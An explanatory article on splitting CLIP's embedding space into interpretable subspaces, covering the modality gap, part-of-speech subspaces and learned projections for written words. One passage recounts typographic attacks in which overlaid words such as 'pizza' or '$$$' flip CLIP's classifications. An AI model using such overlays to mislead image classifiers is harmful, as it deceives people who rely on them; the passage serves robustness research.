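# Disentangled subspaces in vision-language models: do they make visual features interpretable?

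## What a CLIP embedding mixes together, and what separating it would mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar. People use these embeddings to search photo collections, label images and steer image generators.

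A single CLIP embedding holds everything the encoder retains about an image, including the object, what it is doing, the colours, the lighting and the artistic style. Researchers call each of these properties a factor. Factors are entangled when nobody can read or change one separately in the embedding, and disentangled when each has its own part of the embedding that changes only when that factor changes. Several groups have tried to disentangle CLIP by splitting its embedding space into subspaces. This might let people see what the model has picked up from an image or change one property without affecting the others, though a split may allow only one of these.

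### How CLIP learns, and how class names become classifiers

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training runs through batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. A batch allows N × N combinations of an image with a text, of which only N are real. The encoders' weights shift so that real pairs score high and mismatched ones low. Writing xᵢ for the embedding of image i and yⱼ for that of text j, the loss for matching images to texts is

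−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

A second term does the same for matching texts to images, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature τ magnifies differences between scores. It starts at 0.07 and ends near 0.01, where a 0.03 lead in score gives odds of about 20 to 1.

CLIP divides each embedding by its length before comparing it with others. Every embedding therefore lies on a sphere of radius 1 in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and only its direction still carries information. CLIP's loss uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The squared distance between two such vectors is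 2(1 − cosine), so the nearest embedding is always the most similar one.

CLIP's training loss uses one similarity score per image-caption pair and has no separate term for colour, action or style. The embedding can combine those factors in any way that ranks the right caption first. Rotating all image and text embeddings together would leave every score unchanged, so the loss gives no reason for any one coordinate to mean "red". Researchers therefore look for directions and groups of directions instead of reading the coordinates one by one.

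CLIP can classify images without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues point out that the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier. With this method, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of a thousand object classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. Class names alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, but the word "crane" gives both the same embedding. Wrapping each name in "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3%.

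### Goldfish, painters and the word "pizza"

Oldfield and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, show an image whose embedding lies much closer to "goldfish" than to other words that describe it equally well. This is an example of what Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) called task bias in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*. In their example, a building fills most of the image, someone is standing, and the word "note" is legible. Labels for all three would be correct, but CLIP matches the image most closely to "stand".

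Menon and colleagues tested this with photographs that carry two correct labels of different kinds, including 175,335 images that pair an object with visible text. They measured which label's embedding was closer to the image's, and the scores clustered at the two extremes. Across the test images, object labels and text labels were closer almost equally often (50.28% and 49.72%), so CLIP has no fixed preference between them. Which label is closer varies from image to image, often counterintuitively, as when a scrap of lettering outweighs a large object. Rewording the labels gave mixed results. A prefix that announced an action helped the action labels, but a prefix meant to favor objects over actions reduced how often the object label was closer by 37.5%. Rewording can't change the image's embedding, because the image encoder never receives the labels. A small learned addition to the image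 encoder's input made the intended kind of label closer in more than 99% of cases.

Menon and colleagues suspect that an embedding biased towards one task may lack the information needed for another. Their scores can't show whether it does, because they follow the usual zero-shot procedure, in which the low temperature can turn a tiny difference in cosine similarity into near certainty. A label given a very low probability may therefore have had a similarity only slightly below the winner's. The success of the learned addition shows what the encoder can produce from a changed input, but not what information the original embedding contained.

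Averaged over many images, CLIP-like models are biased towards objects. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found this bias in most of the 98 models they studied and traced it to captions. The image encoder is trained to match a caption without access to it, so it does best by giving most weight to whatever a caption is likely to mention. The bias depends on how likely a thing is to be mentioned when it is in the picture. Word frequency alone does not explain it, since attribute words outnumber object words in LAION-2B, a large web collection. To test this, the group trained small models on synthetic digits that varied in colour, thickness and other respects, and changed which factor the captions always named. Each model was biased towards the factor its captions always named.

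The second kind of mixing can occur in the embedding of text alone. When Oldfield and colleagues gave artists' names to an image generator that works from CLIP embeddings, it returned an unpredictable blend of portraits of the artist and pictures in the artist's style. The embedding of the name holds both associations, and a user who wants only the style has no obvious way to separate them. To address this, Oldfield and colleagues use subspaces computed from nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech.

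Written words inside a picture cause the most dramatic failures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Some respond to one subject in whatever form it appears. The "Spider-Man" neuron fires for photographs of the costumed hero, for comic drawings and for an image of the word "spider". Because such a neuron does not distinguish a thing from its name, someone can attack the model with pen and paper. Goh and colleagues took a photograph for which the model's top label was chihuahua, at 17.5%, and overlaid the word "pizza" eight times. The model then gave pizza 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placing the word "trash" over about 8% of the pixels made the model classify 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers, while "$$$" made it classify 36.4% as piggy banks.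 These figures come from one mid-sized 2021 model and from attack words chosen because they worked. Other researchers have since trained projections that suppress written words.

*Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues, 2026) still raises the underlying complaint, using the example of a search with a pastel watercolour of a corgi seen from a low angle. The user cannot predict whether CLIP will rank a plain photograph of a corgi above a similar watercolour of a labrador, and has no way to state a preference.

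### Subspaces and projections

Most of the remedies rest on one geometric operation, projection onto a subspace. In a two-dimensional example, an arrow of length 1 runs from the origin to the point (0.8, 0.6). The horizontal line through the origin carries the object, and the vertical line carries the style. The horizontal line is a subspace because adding or stretching arrows that lie along it gives arrows that also lie along it. Projecting the arrow onto that line means dropping a perpendicular from its tip, which gives (0.8, 0). The remainder, (0, 0.6), lies along the vertical line. That line is the orthogonal complement, the set of all directions at right angles to the subspace, and projecting onto it removes whatever the subspace carries, in this case the object.

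A subspace of CLIP's embedding space may have dozens of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. If the columns of a matrix W are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, then P = WWᵀ projects onto it and I − P projects onto its orthogonal complement. Fioresi and colleagues use a simple version of this as a baseline. They project an image embedding v onto the span of the text embeddings of an attribute's labels, such as the names of colours. If those text embeddings are the rows of a matrix A, the projection is vAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. Colour names have similar embeddings, and the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ prevents the direction they share from being counted several times.

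This split has two problems even in a simple example. First, neither (0.8, 0) nor (0, 0.6) has length 1, so both are off the unit sphere. Rescaling them gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which erases the difference between a picture with a faint style and one with a strong style. Second, the projection is orthogonal even when the directions of the factors are not. If the style direction were at 60 degrees to the object direction, removing the object direction would also remove a quarter of the style vector's squared length, and nothing in the formula would show the loss.

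### The gap between images and text

Many splits start from text embeddings because word lists are easy to make. Researchers then apply these splits to images, which assumes that the two encoders arrange their embeddings similarly. However, the image and text embeddings do not overlap on the unit sphere.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this the modality gap and defined it as the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. For 5,000 captioned photographs, this gap had a length of 0.82 on a sphere of radius 1. Each encoder's outputs fill only a narrow cone. The average cosine was 0.47 between two random images from this set and 0.51 between two random captions, compared with zero for directions spread evenly over the sphere. Liang and colleagues found such cones even in networks with random weights, with a different cone for each random initialization.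 They argue that the gap exists before training and that the contrastive loss preserves it.

Later experiments are evidence against random starting weights as the main cause of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) removed the suspected causes in an idealised setting and still found a gap after training. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both of them altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The embeddings coincided at the start but separated at once when trained at a temperature of 0.01. Mager and colleagues explain that two independent encoders can lower the loss on mismatched pairs by moving their embeddings apart, and that this happens only at low temperatures. Schrodi and colleagues again attribute the gap to captions,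 which leave out most of what their images show. In their synthetic data, the gap shrank as captions grew more complete, and training closed it when captions were full. The two accounts are compatible, since the digit copies also differed by random rotation, cropping and noise. CLIP has both incomplete captions and a temperature of 0.01.

For a split learned from text, the shape of the offset between image and text embeddings matters more than its cause. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that a constant vector g approximates this offset, particularly for averages over a class, and that g is perpendicular to the directions in which images and texts vary. If that held exactly, subspaces derived from text would apply to images without loss. An image embedding would equal its text embedding y plus g, and projecting it onto a subspace perpendicular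 to g would give P(y + g) = Py. The subspace would have to come from differences between texts, with their mean subtracted first, because raw text embeddings share an offset that images lack.

A constant offset would also preserve the order of neighbours. If "cat" is nearer to "dog" than to "truck" among texts, the same should hold among images. Schrodi and colleagues checked this with class averages, counting the swaps needed to turn one list of neighbours into the other. Identical lists score 0 and unrelated lists about 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on a set of ten classes and 0.50, no better than chance, on a finer-grained set of a hundred. A broad direction such as animal against vehicle may well carry over from text to images, but finer distinctions need testing on images themselves.

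### Four claims in one word

"Disentangled" can refer to four different claims about an embedding that has been split into parts. The weakest is separation, which means that information about one factor is in one part, with little in the others. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings. If a probe can still predict the style from the part meant for the object, style information has leaked into that part.

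Naming a subspace adds the claim that people can correctly say what it carries. Suppose a subspace changes with a painting's palette but not with the object depicted. Calling it "brushwork" would be wrong, even though it is cleanly separated from the object. Names based on a few examples are easily wrong. CLIP has a neuron that fires for piggy banks, and someone who had seen it respond only to photographs might name it after them. It also fires for the string "$$$", so OpenAI's summary *Multimodal neurons* calls it a finance neuron, and OpenAI could use the string to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Some concepts have no single neuron to name. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, yet OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They suspect that a direction, or some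 more complicated shape, holds the information.

The model must also use the part, meaning that its output depends on it, and a successful probe does not establish this. Because a subspace and its complement are perpendicular, the similarity of an image x and a text y is exactly x·y = (Px)·(Py) + (x − Px)·(y − Py), where P projects onto the subspace. If all the candidate captions have the same component inside the subspace, the first term adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect which caption scores highest, however well a probe reads that part of the image.

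The strongest claim is selective change, which means that altering one part of the embedding changes one property and nothing else. Testing this requires altering that part and then checking whether all other properties stayed the same.

Being able to name what a part of the embedding represents matters for transparency, and being able to change that part alone matters for control. Control doesn't require a name, since a slider that changed only the colour would work just as well if it were labelled "17". But both transparency and control require that the model's output depend on the part, because a part that the output ignores can't be used to explain or change the model's behaviour. Separation helps with all of this, but it doesn't by itself provide understanding or control.

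The modality gap shows that people can sometimes read part of an embedding but not safely change it. Schrodi and colleagues compared each coordinate's average over images with its average over captions. Most coordinates barely differed, but a few differed enormously, and two were enough to tell every image from every caption. The group then set the most divergent coordinates to zero, one after another, and rescaled the rest. This closed the gap, but performance at matching images with captions fell sharply and only partly recovered. Attempts to close the gap by shifting the embeddings have also tended to lower performance, as *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. The coordinates that separated images from captions also varied widely within a modality, so they carried more information than just whether the input was an image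 or text. They had some of the largest values in the embedding, and rescaling without them changed which images and captions were neighbours.

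## Subspaces computed from nouns, verbs and adjectives

Nouns tend to name objects, verbs tend to name actions, and adjectives tend to describe how something looks. Oldfield and colleagues use this loose correspondence in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* to separate kinds of visual property without labelled images. They embed a long list of nouns with CLIP's text encoder and find the directions in which nouns vary a lot and other words vary little. They treat the subspace these directions span as the part of CLIP's space that represents objects. They compute a subspace each for adjectives, verbs and adverbs in the same way.

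The words come from WordNet, a database of English that lists words by part of speech and meaning. A word like "dance" is both a noun and a verb, so its embedding would belong to two classes. Oldfield and colleagues therefore dropped every word that appears under more than one part of speech, which left 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs. Embedding them all took about 29 minutes. Computing the four subspaces then took 1.1 seconds, because the problem has an exact solution and needs no training.

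### The objective and its solution

Let Xᵢ be a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of the words in class i, and let W be a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length 1. The product WᵀXᵢ contains the coordinates of these embeddings within the subspace spanned by the columns of W. The sum of their squares is ‖WᵀXᵢ‖², which is large if the embeddings have large components in the subspace and zero if they are all perpendicular to it.

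For a target class i, such as nouns, the method picks the W that maximises

(1 − λ) ‖WᵀXᵢ‖² − λ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖WᵀXⱼ‖²

The first term adds the variation of the target class inside the subspace, and the second subtracts the variation of every other class. λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the subtraction.

For any matrix A, the sum of squared entries equals the trace of AAᵀ, which is the sum of that matrix's diagonal. So ‖WᵀXⱼ‖² = tr(WᵀXⱼXⱼᵀW) for each class j. Traces add, and the whole objective collapses to

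tr(WᵀCᵢW), where Cᵢ = (1 − λ) XᵢXᵢᵀ − λ Σⱼ≠ᵢ XⱼXⱼᵀ

The matrix Cᵢ is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that Cᵢ stretches or flips without turning. Each eigenvalue is the stretching factor, and here it equals the weighted variation of the target class along that direction minus the weighted variation of the others. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the best single direction, the next is the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Taking the k leading eigenvectors as the columns of W maximises the trace. One computation gives the full ranking, so a user can change k later without repeating it.

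Nouns outnumber adverbs by almost 29 to 1. Dividing each class's term in the objective by the number of words in that class can correct for such differences. This turns sums into averages and leaves the solution in the same form.

At λ = 0, the method reduces to principal component analysis (PCA) of the nouns, which finds the directions where nouns vary most, even if adjectives also vary along them. At λ = 1, it finds the directions where the other classes vary least, whether or not nouns vary there. Oldfield and colleagues used λ = ½ in all their main experiments. With four classes, this setting gives each of the three other classes as much weight as the target, so a direction scores above zero for nouns only if nouns vary more along it than adjectives, verbs and adverbs combined. If all four classes have about the same total variation v, the eigenvalues add up to about (v − 3v)/2 = −v.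 Some directions must then have negative scores, and a large enough k will include them.

Oldfield and colleagues want directions along which nouns differ from one another. A part-of-speech classifier doesn't need these. It could tell nouns from verbs using one direction in which every noun sits at +1 and every verb at −1, though that direction couldn't distinguish a cat from a truck. *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (2026) trains such a classifier on ordinary word embeddings, and three dimensions out of several hundred are enough. The formula Oldfield and colleagues use doesn't quite ensure that words of the same class differ along the directions it finds, because it measures squared distance from a centre that all four classes share. If all verbs sat close together but far from that centre, the direction towards them would score well in the verb subspace without distinguishing one verb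 from another. Nouns make up 79% of the word list, so if the centre is the mean of the whole list, it lies close to the nouns, and the problem is worse for the smaller classes.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the embedding space has three dimensions and there are only two classes, nouns and adjectives. Along the three axes, the average squared coordinates are 4, 1 and 2 for nouns and 1, 3 and 2 for adjectives. With λ = ½, the matrix for nouns is

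C = ½ diag(4, 1, 2) − ½ diag(1, 3, 2) = diag(1.5, −1, 0)

The matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvectors are the axes. The first axis has a score of 1.5 and is specific to nouns, which vary four times as much along it as adjectives do. The second has a score of −1 and is specific to adjectives. The third has a score of 0 because both classes vary equally along it.

With k = 1, the noun subspace is the first axis, which holds 4 of the 7 units of noun variation and 1 of the 6 units of adjective variation. With k = 2, it also includes the shared axis and holds 6 of the 7 noun units and 3 of the 6 adjective units. The objective is 1.5 in both cases, so it cannot be used to choose between them, and whether the shared axis counts as "noun" depends entirely on the choice of k.

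The subtraction matters most when a shared direction is strong. If both classes had 5 units on the third axis instead of 2, PCA on the nouns would rank that axis first, even though adjectives vary just as much there. With λ = ½, the third axis would still score 0, and the first axis would still rank first.

For adjectives, every sign in the matrix flips, giving diag(−1.5, 1, 0). An adjective subspace with k = 2 consists of the second and third axes, so it shares the third axis with the noun subspace of the same size. For most of their generated images, Oldfield and colleagues used noun and adjective subspaces of 768 dimensions each, in a CLIP model with 1,024. Two subspaces of that size must share at least 768 + 768 − 1,024 = 512 dimensions, so they cannot be separate, although the names "noun subspace" and "adjective subspace" suggest that they are.

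Oldfield and colleagues name the choice of k, the number of dimensions in a subspace, as a limitation, and they set it separately for each task. They used 32 dimensions to remove the content from artists' names and 500 for classification. They did not adopt the natural rule of keeping only directions with positive eigenvalues.

A small k has a drawback too, since it may lose fine distinctions. *LiteEmbed* (2026) applies PCA to CLIP's text embeddings of animals, vehicles and foods. The first component mainly separates broad categories, such as a British Shorthair cat from an SUV. The fourth is better at separating a Maine Coon from a Bengal cat. If the noun ranking follows a similar order, a noun subspace would need fewer dimensions to distinguish cats from cars than to distinguish one breed from another.

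### The version on the sphere

An ordinary projection moves embeddings off CLIP's sphere, and rescaling them to put them back erases differences in strength. Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by working in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the sphere at one point. They use the intrinsic mean μ of the embeddings as that point, which has the smallest total squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the sphere's surface.

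The logarithmic map carries an embedding z from the sphere to the tangent space. If θ = arccos(z·μ) is the angle between z and μ, then

Log(z) = θ u, where u is z − (z·μ)μ rescaled to length 1

The result points from μ towards z, and its length is the angle between them. The exponential map reverses the step:

Exp(v) = cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v/‖v‖

The method computes Cᵢ and its eigenvectors from the mapped words. To project an embedding, it applies the logarithmic map, projects the result onto the subspace, and maps it back to the sphere with the exponential map.

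For example, if μ = (0, 0, 1) and z = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), the angle between them is arccos(0.8) = 0.644 radians, and the tangent vector at μ is (0.515, 0.386, 0). If the first axis represents the object, projecting onto it leaves (0.515, 0, 0). The exponential map turns this into the unit vector (0.492, 0, 0.870). An embedding with a smaller object component would end up closer to μ, so the result preserves differences in the size of that component.

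The tangent space also excludes the direction of μ, so the component that all the embeddings share no longer counts as variation. Euclidean subspaces, computed without this step, gave lower classification accuracy on almost every dataset.

If μ is the mean of the word embeddings, the modality gap offsets all image embeddings from μ in roughly the same direction. The projection may also remove part of this shared offset, but the paper does not measure this effect.

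### How much of each word lies in each subspace

For the first numerical test, Oldfield and colleagues took 5,000 words from each class except adverbs, for which the list has only 3,910. They mapped the words to the tangent space, projected them onto each of the four subspaces and averaged the squared lengths of the projections. A good split would give large values when words are projected onto their own class's subspace and values near zero otherwise.

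They compared λ = ½ with two baselines. The first fits each subspace only to words of its own class, like PCA in the tangent space. Words of that class kept their length in the subspace, but words of other classes also kept much of theirs. The second baseline only minimises the variation of the other classes, which corresponds to λ = 1. Plots of individual words in the supplement show that nearly all of them shrink towards zero at this setting, including words of the subspace's own class. At λ = ½, words stayed long in their own class's subspace and were much shorter in the others. In the supplement, they repeat the comparison on a larger CLIP model and again choose λ = ½.

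This result wasn't guaranteed, because no choice of W could have separated nouns from adjectives if they varied along the same directions in the same proportions. But the test measures the same quantities that the method optimises, using words from the lists that defined the subspaces. Words left out of the computation would have made a harder test.

Adjectives can also leak information into the noun subspace even when their projections onto it are short. Suppose every adjective had a coordinate of +0.05 or −0.05 along some direction in the noun subspace, positive for light things and negative for dark ones. This would add only 0.0025 to the squared length, but a linear probe could use it to distinguish light from dark perfectly. The test also uses only words, so it shows that CLIP's text encoder places nouns and adjectives differently, but doesn't directly show that its image encoder does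 the same for objects and appearances.

### Classifying images in the noun subspace

In the second test, Oldfield and colleagues projected image embeddings onto the noun subspace and compared them with the unprojected embeddings of the class names. If the subspace keeps what an image shows and drops how it looks, zero-shot accuracy should rise. With ViT-B/32, a CLIP model that divides images into patches 32 pixels wide, accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets, all except Flowers102. The supplement adds results for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, and ViT-L/14, a larger network.

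| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.5 → 57.8 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 69.0 → 70.1 |
| UT Zappos (shoes) | 82.2 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 88.1 | 90.4 → 90.1 |
| Flowers102 | 62.5 → 61.0 | 65.2 → 65.4 | 74.6 → 74.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 29.1 → 29.8 | 48.0 → 55.0 | 59.7 → 58.9 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 37.8 → 44.7 | 41.9 → 48.6 | 35.7 → 46.4 |
| Datasets with higher accuracy | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

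*Zero-shot accuracy in per cent, before and after projection onto the noun subspace.*

The ImageNet gain is small but consistent across the three models. The large gain on shoes becomes a small loss in both of the other models, and the loss on flowers becomes a tiny gain, so neither the shoe result nor the flower result is good evidence of what the noun subspace contains.

The projection in this test kept k = 500 of 512 dimensions. It makes more sense to think of it as deleting 12 directions. In the flat version of the method, if u₁ to u₁₂ are the deleted directions, x is the image and y is a class name, the score after projection is

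(Px)·y = x·y − Σₘ (uₘ·x)(uₘ·y)

Dividing by the new length of the image embedding rescales all the class scores equally, so it can't change which class ranks first. A deleted direction can affect the predicted class only if the class names differ along it. The 12 deleted directions are the lowest in the noun ranking, where the other parts of speech vary most relative to nouns. In the three-dimensional example, deleting them corresponds to k = 2, which removes the adjective axis and keeps the shared one.

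*Selective Vision-Language Subspace Projection for Few-shot CLIP* (2024) points out that a projection which keeps nearly all directions is almost the identity matrix, so its output is almost the same as its input. The PCA baseline of Oldfield and colleagues behaves this way. With ViT-B/32, it left accuracy unchanged on 10 of the 15 datasets and never changed it by more than 0.4 points. The noun subspace also deletes few directions, but it did change accuracy, so the choice of directions matters. It also beat the baseline that fits nouns alone in the tangent space on all 15 datasets. This is decent evidence that subtracting the other word classes helps, and that CLIP's normal classifications depend on the deleted directions.

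It is poor evidence for a compact noun subspace. With 500 dimensions left, the "noun" part could still contain colour, style and action. Testing for a compact subspace would mean lowering k to perhaps 50 and checking that the object stays readable while the style does not. The supplement varies k but shows the effect only in generated images.

The experiment with the larger model may have used a k above 500, although the supplement describes the set-up as identical. This model's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so if k was still 500, the projection deleted 268 directions, which would make this a harsher test. But PCA matched unprojected CLIP to a tenth of a point on all 15 datasets with this model, which would be surprising after such a large cut.

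Accuracy can also rise after a projection for reasons unrelated to parts of speech. *DEFTS* (2026) proves that zero-shot predictions depend only on the part of the image embedding that lies in the span of the class-name embeddings. For a dataset with ten classes, this span has at most ten dimensions out of 512. The paper then projects image embeddings onto the span, averages them within each class, and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. This was significantly more accurate than standard zero-shot CLIP, and on several datasets, such as Food101, it also beat class averages in the full space. Since the span was not chosen to exclude appearance, a rise in accuracy shows only that a projection removed something unhelpful for the task, not what it removed.

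The 1.3-point gain that Oldfield and colleagues reported on ImageNet may come from compensating for the use of bare class names. They compared images with class names alone, while CLIP learned mostly from longer texts. Radford and colleagues reported a gain of about the same size from adding "A photo of a …" to each class name. The two changes may partly correct the same problem, and combining them would have tested this.

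FER2013, whose labels are facial expressions, has the largest accuracy gain with both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, rising by 10.7 points with the latter. A facial expression is neither an object nor a visual style, so the gain is hard to explain if the noun subspace isolates objects, but easier if it isolates whatever nouns name, including emotions.

### What nouns and adjectives refer to

WordNet sorts nouns into 26 categories, according to the list Debian publishes with its software manuals. These include animals, plants, foods, people and man-made objects, but also acts, attributes, feelings, shapes, states, relations and periods of time. The premise concerns only nouns that name objects, but the computation uses every noun left on the list. A noun for a shape or an attribute therefore adds to the noun variation in some direction and counts against that direction in the adjective subspace.

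Nouns such as "Cubism" and "watercolour" also describe how a picture looks, so their effect on the subspaces is hard to predict from grammar. When Oldfield and colleagues generated images from artists' names, which are nouns, deleting the adjective subspace removed the artistic style and left the person. This supports the method because it suggests that the adjective subspace captures appearance even when the word that evokes it isn't an adjective.

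The filter also removes the most basic colour words. It drops any word found in two classes from both lists, and WordNet lists "red", "blue" and "green" as nouns as well as adjectives. The adjective subspace is therefore computed from 18,021 adjectives that don't include them. It still covers colour to some extent, since deleting it removed "red" from generated images. However, that projection deleted 768 of 1,024 dimensions, so it may have removed much besides appearance. Many of the adjectives left in the list have little to do with appearance. For example, WordNet has a category of relational adjectives, such as "municipal", which link one noun to another.

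Some words have two senses within one class, and the filter does not catch them. WordNet 3.0 lists more than one sense for 14% of nouns, 23% of adjectives and 46% of verbs, according to its *wnstats* page. The bird and the machine called "crane" are both nouns, so no split by part of speech can separate them. Oldfield and colleagues showed that a narrower word list can help. They computed a subspace from 2,758 animal names. Projecting "a photo of a crane" onto it selected the bird sense, and removing it from "a photo of a bass" left the guitar sense.

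The boundaries between word classes are uncertain. *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* discusses Arabic masdars, which have the meaning of verbs but behave morphologically as nouns, and Slavic ordinal numerals, which behave like adjectives. English words such as "painting" are also hard to classify. Dropping words that WordNet lists under more than one class removes many of these cases, but it also removed about 5% of WordNet's nouns, 16% of its adjectives and 37% of its verbs. The missing verbs include "run", "walk", "jump" and "dance", which are some of the actions most likely to appear in a photograph.

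### The verb subspace

The verb subspace has been tested far less than the noun and adjective subspaces. Oldfield and colleagues include verbs in the test of word lengths and in the plots for different values of λ. But their classification experiment uses the noun subspace, and they generate images by removing noun, adjective or narrower thematic subspaces. They don't measure how well the verb subspace can be used to recognise actions in images.

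CLIP's results with verbs are a reason to expect problems with subspaces computed from them. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025) used CLIP to match photographs from the imSitu dataset to 504 single verbs. CLIP ranked the labelled verb first for about 25% of the images and in the top five for fewer than half. Exact matching is a harsh standard, because a photograph of a marching band shows both "marching" and "performing". Yao and colleagues estimate that a typical image fits about four distinct groups of verbs. More than half of the verbs fell into several groups, so a single verb often covers visually different activities.

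Yao and colleagues then changed only the verb in a full caption, turning "The man kneads clay at the garage" into "The man eats clay at the garage". The average similarity between image and caption fell only from 0.274 to 0.260, or to 0.262 with random verbs. They conclude that the surrounding words dominate the score. But at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.014 still gives odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the correct caption. The verb therefore does affect CLIP's score, but a difference in almost any noun could outweigh it.

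Another decomposition of CLIP embeddings shows the same imbalance. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) expresses an embedding as a weighted sum of a few words from a large vocabulary. Across several datasets, most of these words were nouns, by a wide margin, and the few verbs and adjectives had much smaller weights. The suggested explanation is that nouns already carry much of the information that adjectives and verbs would add. If so, a method that looks for variation unique to verbs will find only the information that nouns don't already carry.

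In some video datasets, the visible objects identify an activity better than the verbs do. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) used one AI model to describe frames from video clips and another to reduce the descriptions to either a list of visible objects or verbs with all mention of objects removed. A text-embedding model then predicted the activity from each version, without training on the dataset. On UCF101, a standard set of action clips, objects alone gave 63.3% accuracy and verbs alone gave 50.8%. On the larger Kinetics-400, objects gave 45.9% and verbs 24.8%. Many of the labels, such as "playing piano", name an object, which favours the object lists. The advantage disappeared on Something-Something v2, a set of simple manipulations designed to make objects uninformative, where verbs scored 5.8% and objects 5.3%.

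These results concern text descriptions, not CLIP embeddings, but they bear on how well any subspaces could separate objects from actions. A piano and a person on a bench make "playing" likely even without the verb. A noun subspace that represents objects faithfully will therefore also contain clues to the action, and a probe for actions would succeed in it. Certain objects and actions occur together in the world, so a better choice of eigenvectors can't remove these clues without also removing information about the objects.

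Some evidence is more favourable to verbs. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) produces heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a CLIP match. Adding "stand" to "skis" highlighted the skier's legs as well as the skis, and adding "feed" to "sheep" highlighted the people's hands. The verb evidently adds something the noun lacks, but these are individual examples, and heat maps show which parts of an image affect the match, not whether verbs have their own directions in the embedding.

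*The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) uses the same premise about word classes to predict brain recordings of people looking at images. A vision model predicted the recordings better when combined with language-model representations of the nouns or adjectives in the image descriptions, but not when combined with those of the verbs.

*Training-free Editioning of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) is one of the few papers to test verb subspaces directly. It builds them from sentence templates instead of dictionary lists and uses them to restrict an image generator to a chosen action. Its results cover three verbs, "sitting", "sleeping" and "racing". Fioresi and colleagues evaluate action as an attribute on a set of 40 human activities, but they learn the transformation from labelled images.

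## Projections learned from paired images

Pairs of images can define a factor directly, whereas parts of speech define objects and appearances only indirectly. If two photographs are identical except that one has a word drawn across it, any difference between their embeddings comes from the word. With thousands of such pairs, a researcher can train one projection that keeps this difference and another that drops it. The part-of-speech subspaces have to carry over from text to images, but this split does not, because it is learned from image embeddings.

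### Written words

Written words are a convenient first case because a computer can add them to a photograph without changing anything else. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, used them to study the confusion behind attacks like the "pizza" overlay. Using only the image encoder, they first matched ImageNet photographs with pictures of the class names written on a white background. The right class name was closest for 10.58% of photographs, about a hundred times the chance rate, so the encoder tends to place a picture of a word near pictures of the thing it names. But CLIP also matched pictures of random letters to the right string out of 20,000 in 61.77% of cases, which suggested that it processes spelling partly independently of meaning.

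Each training example for the projections has five parts:

- a photograph from ImageNet;
- its label as text, beginning "an image of";
- a picture of a string of letters on a white background;
- the same string as text;
- the photograph with the string drawn on it.

Half of the strings are English words and half are random letters.

Materzyńska and colleagues form six pairs from these parts. Three pairs share their writing: the drawn string with the typed string, and the altered photograph with each of those two. The other three share what they show: the original photograph with its label, the altered photograph with that label, and the altered photograph with the original. For each pair, they multiply both embeddings by a matrix W and compute CLIP's usual matching loss. The "learn to spell" projection is the W that minimises

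L_writing − L_visual + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

where L_writing and L_visual are the sums of the losses for the two groups of pairs. Swapping the signs of these two sums gives the "forget to spell" projection. In both cases, the version they finally chose used all three losses that pull pairs together but only one of the three that push pairs apart.

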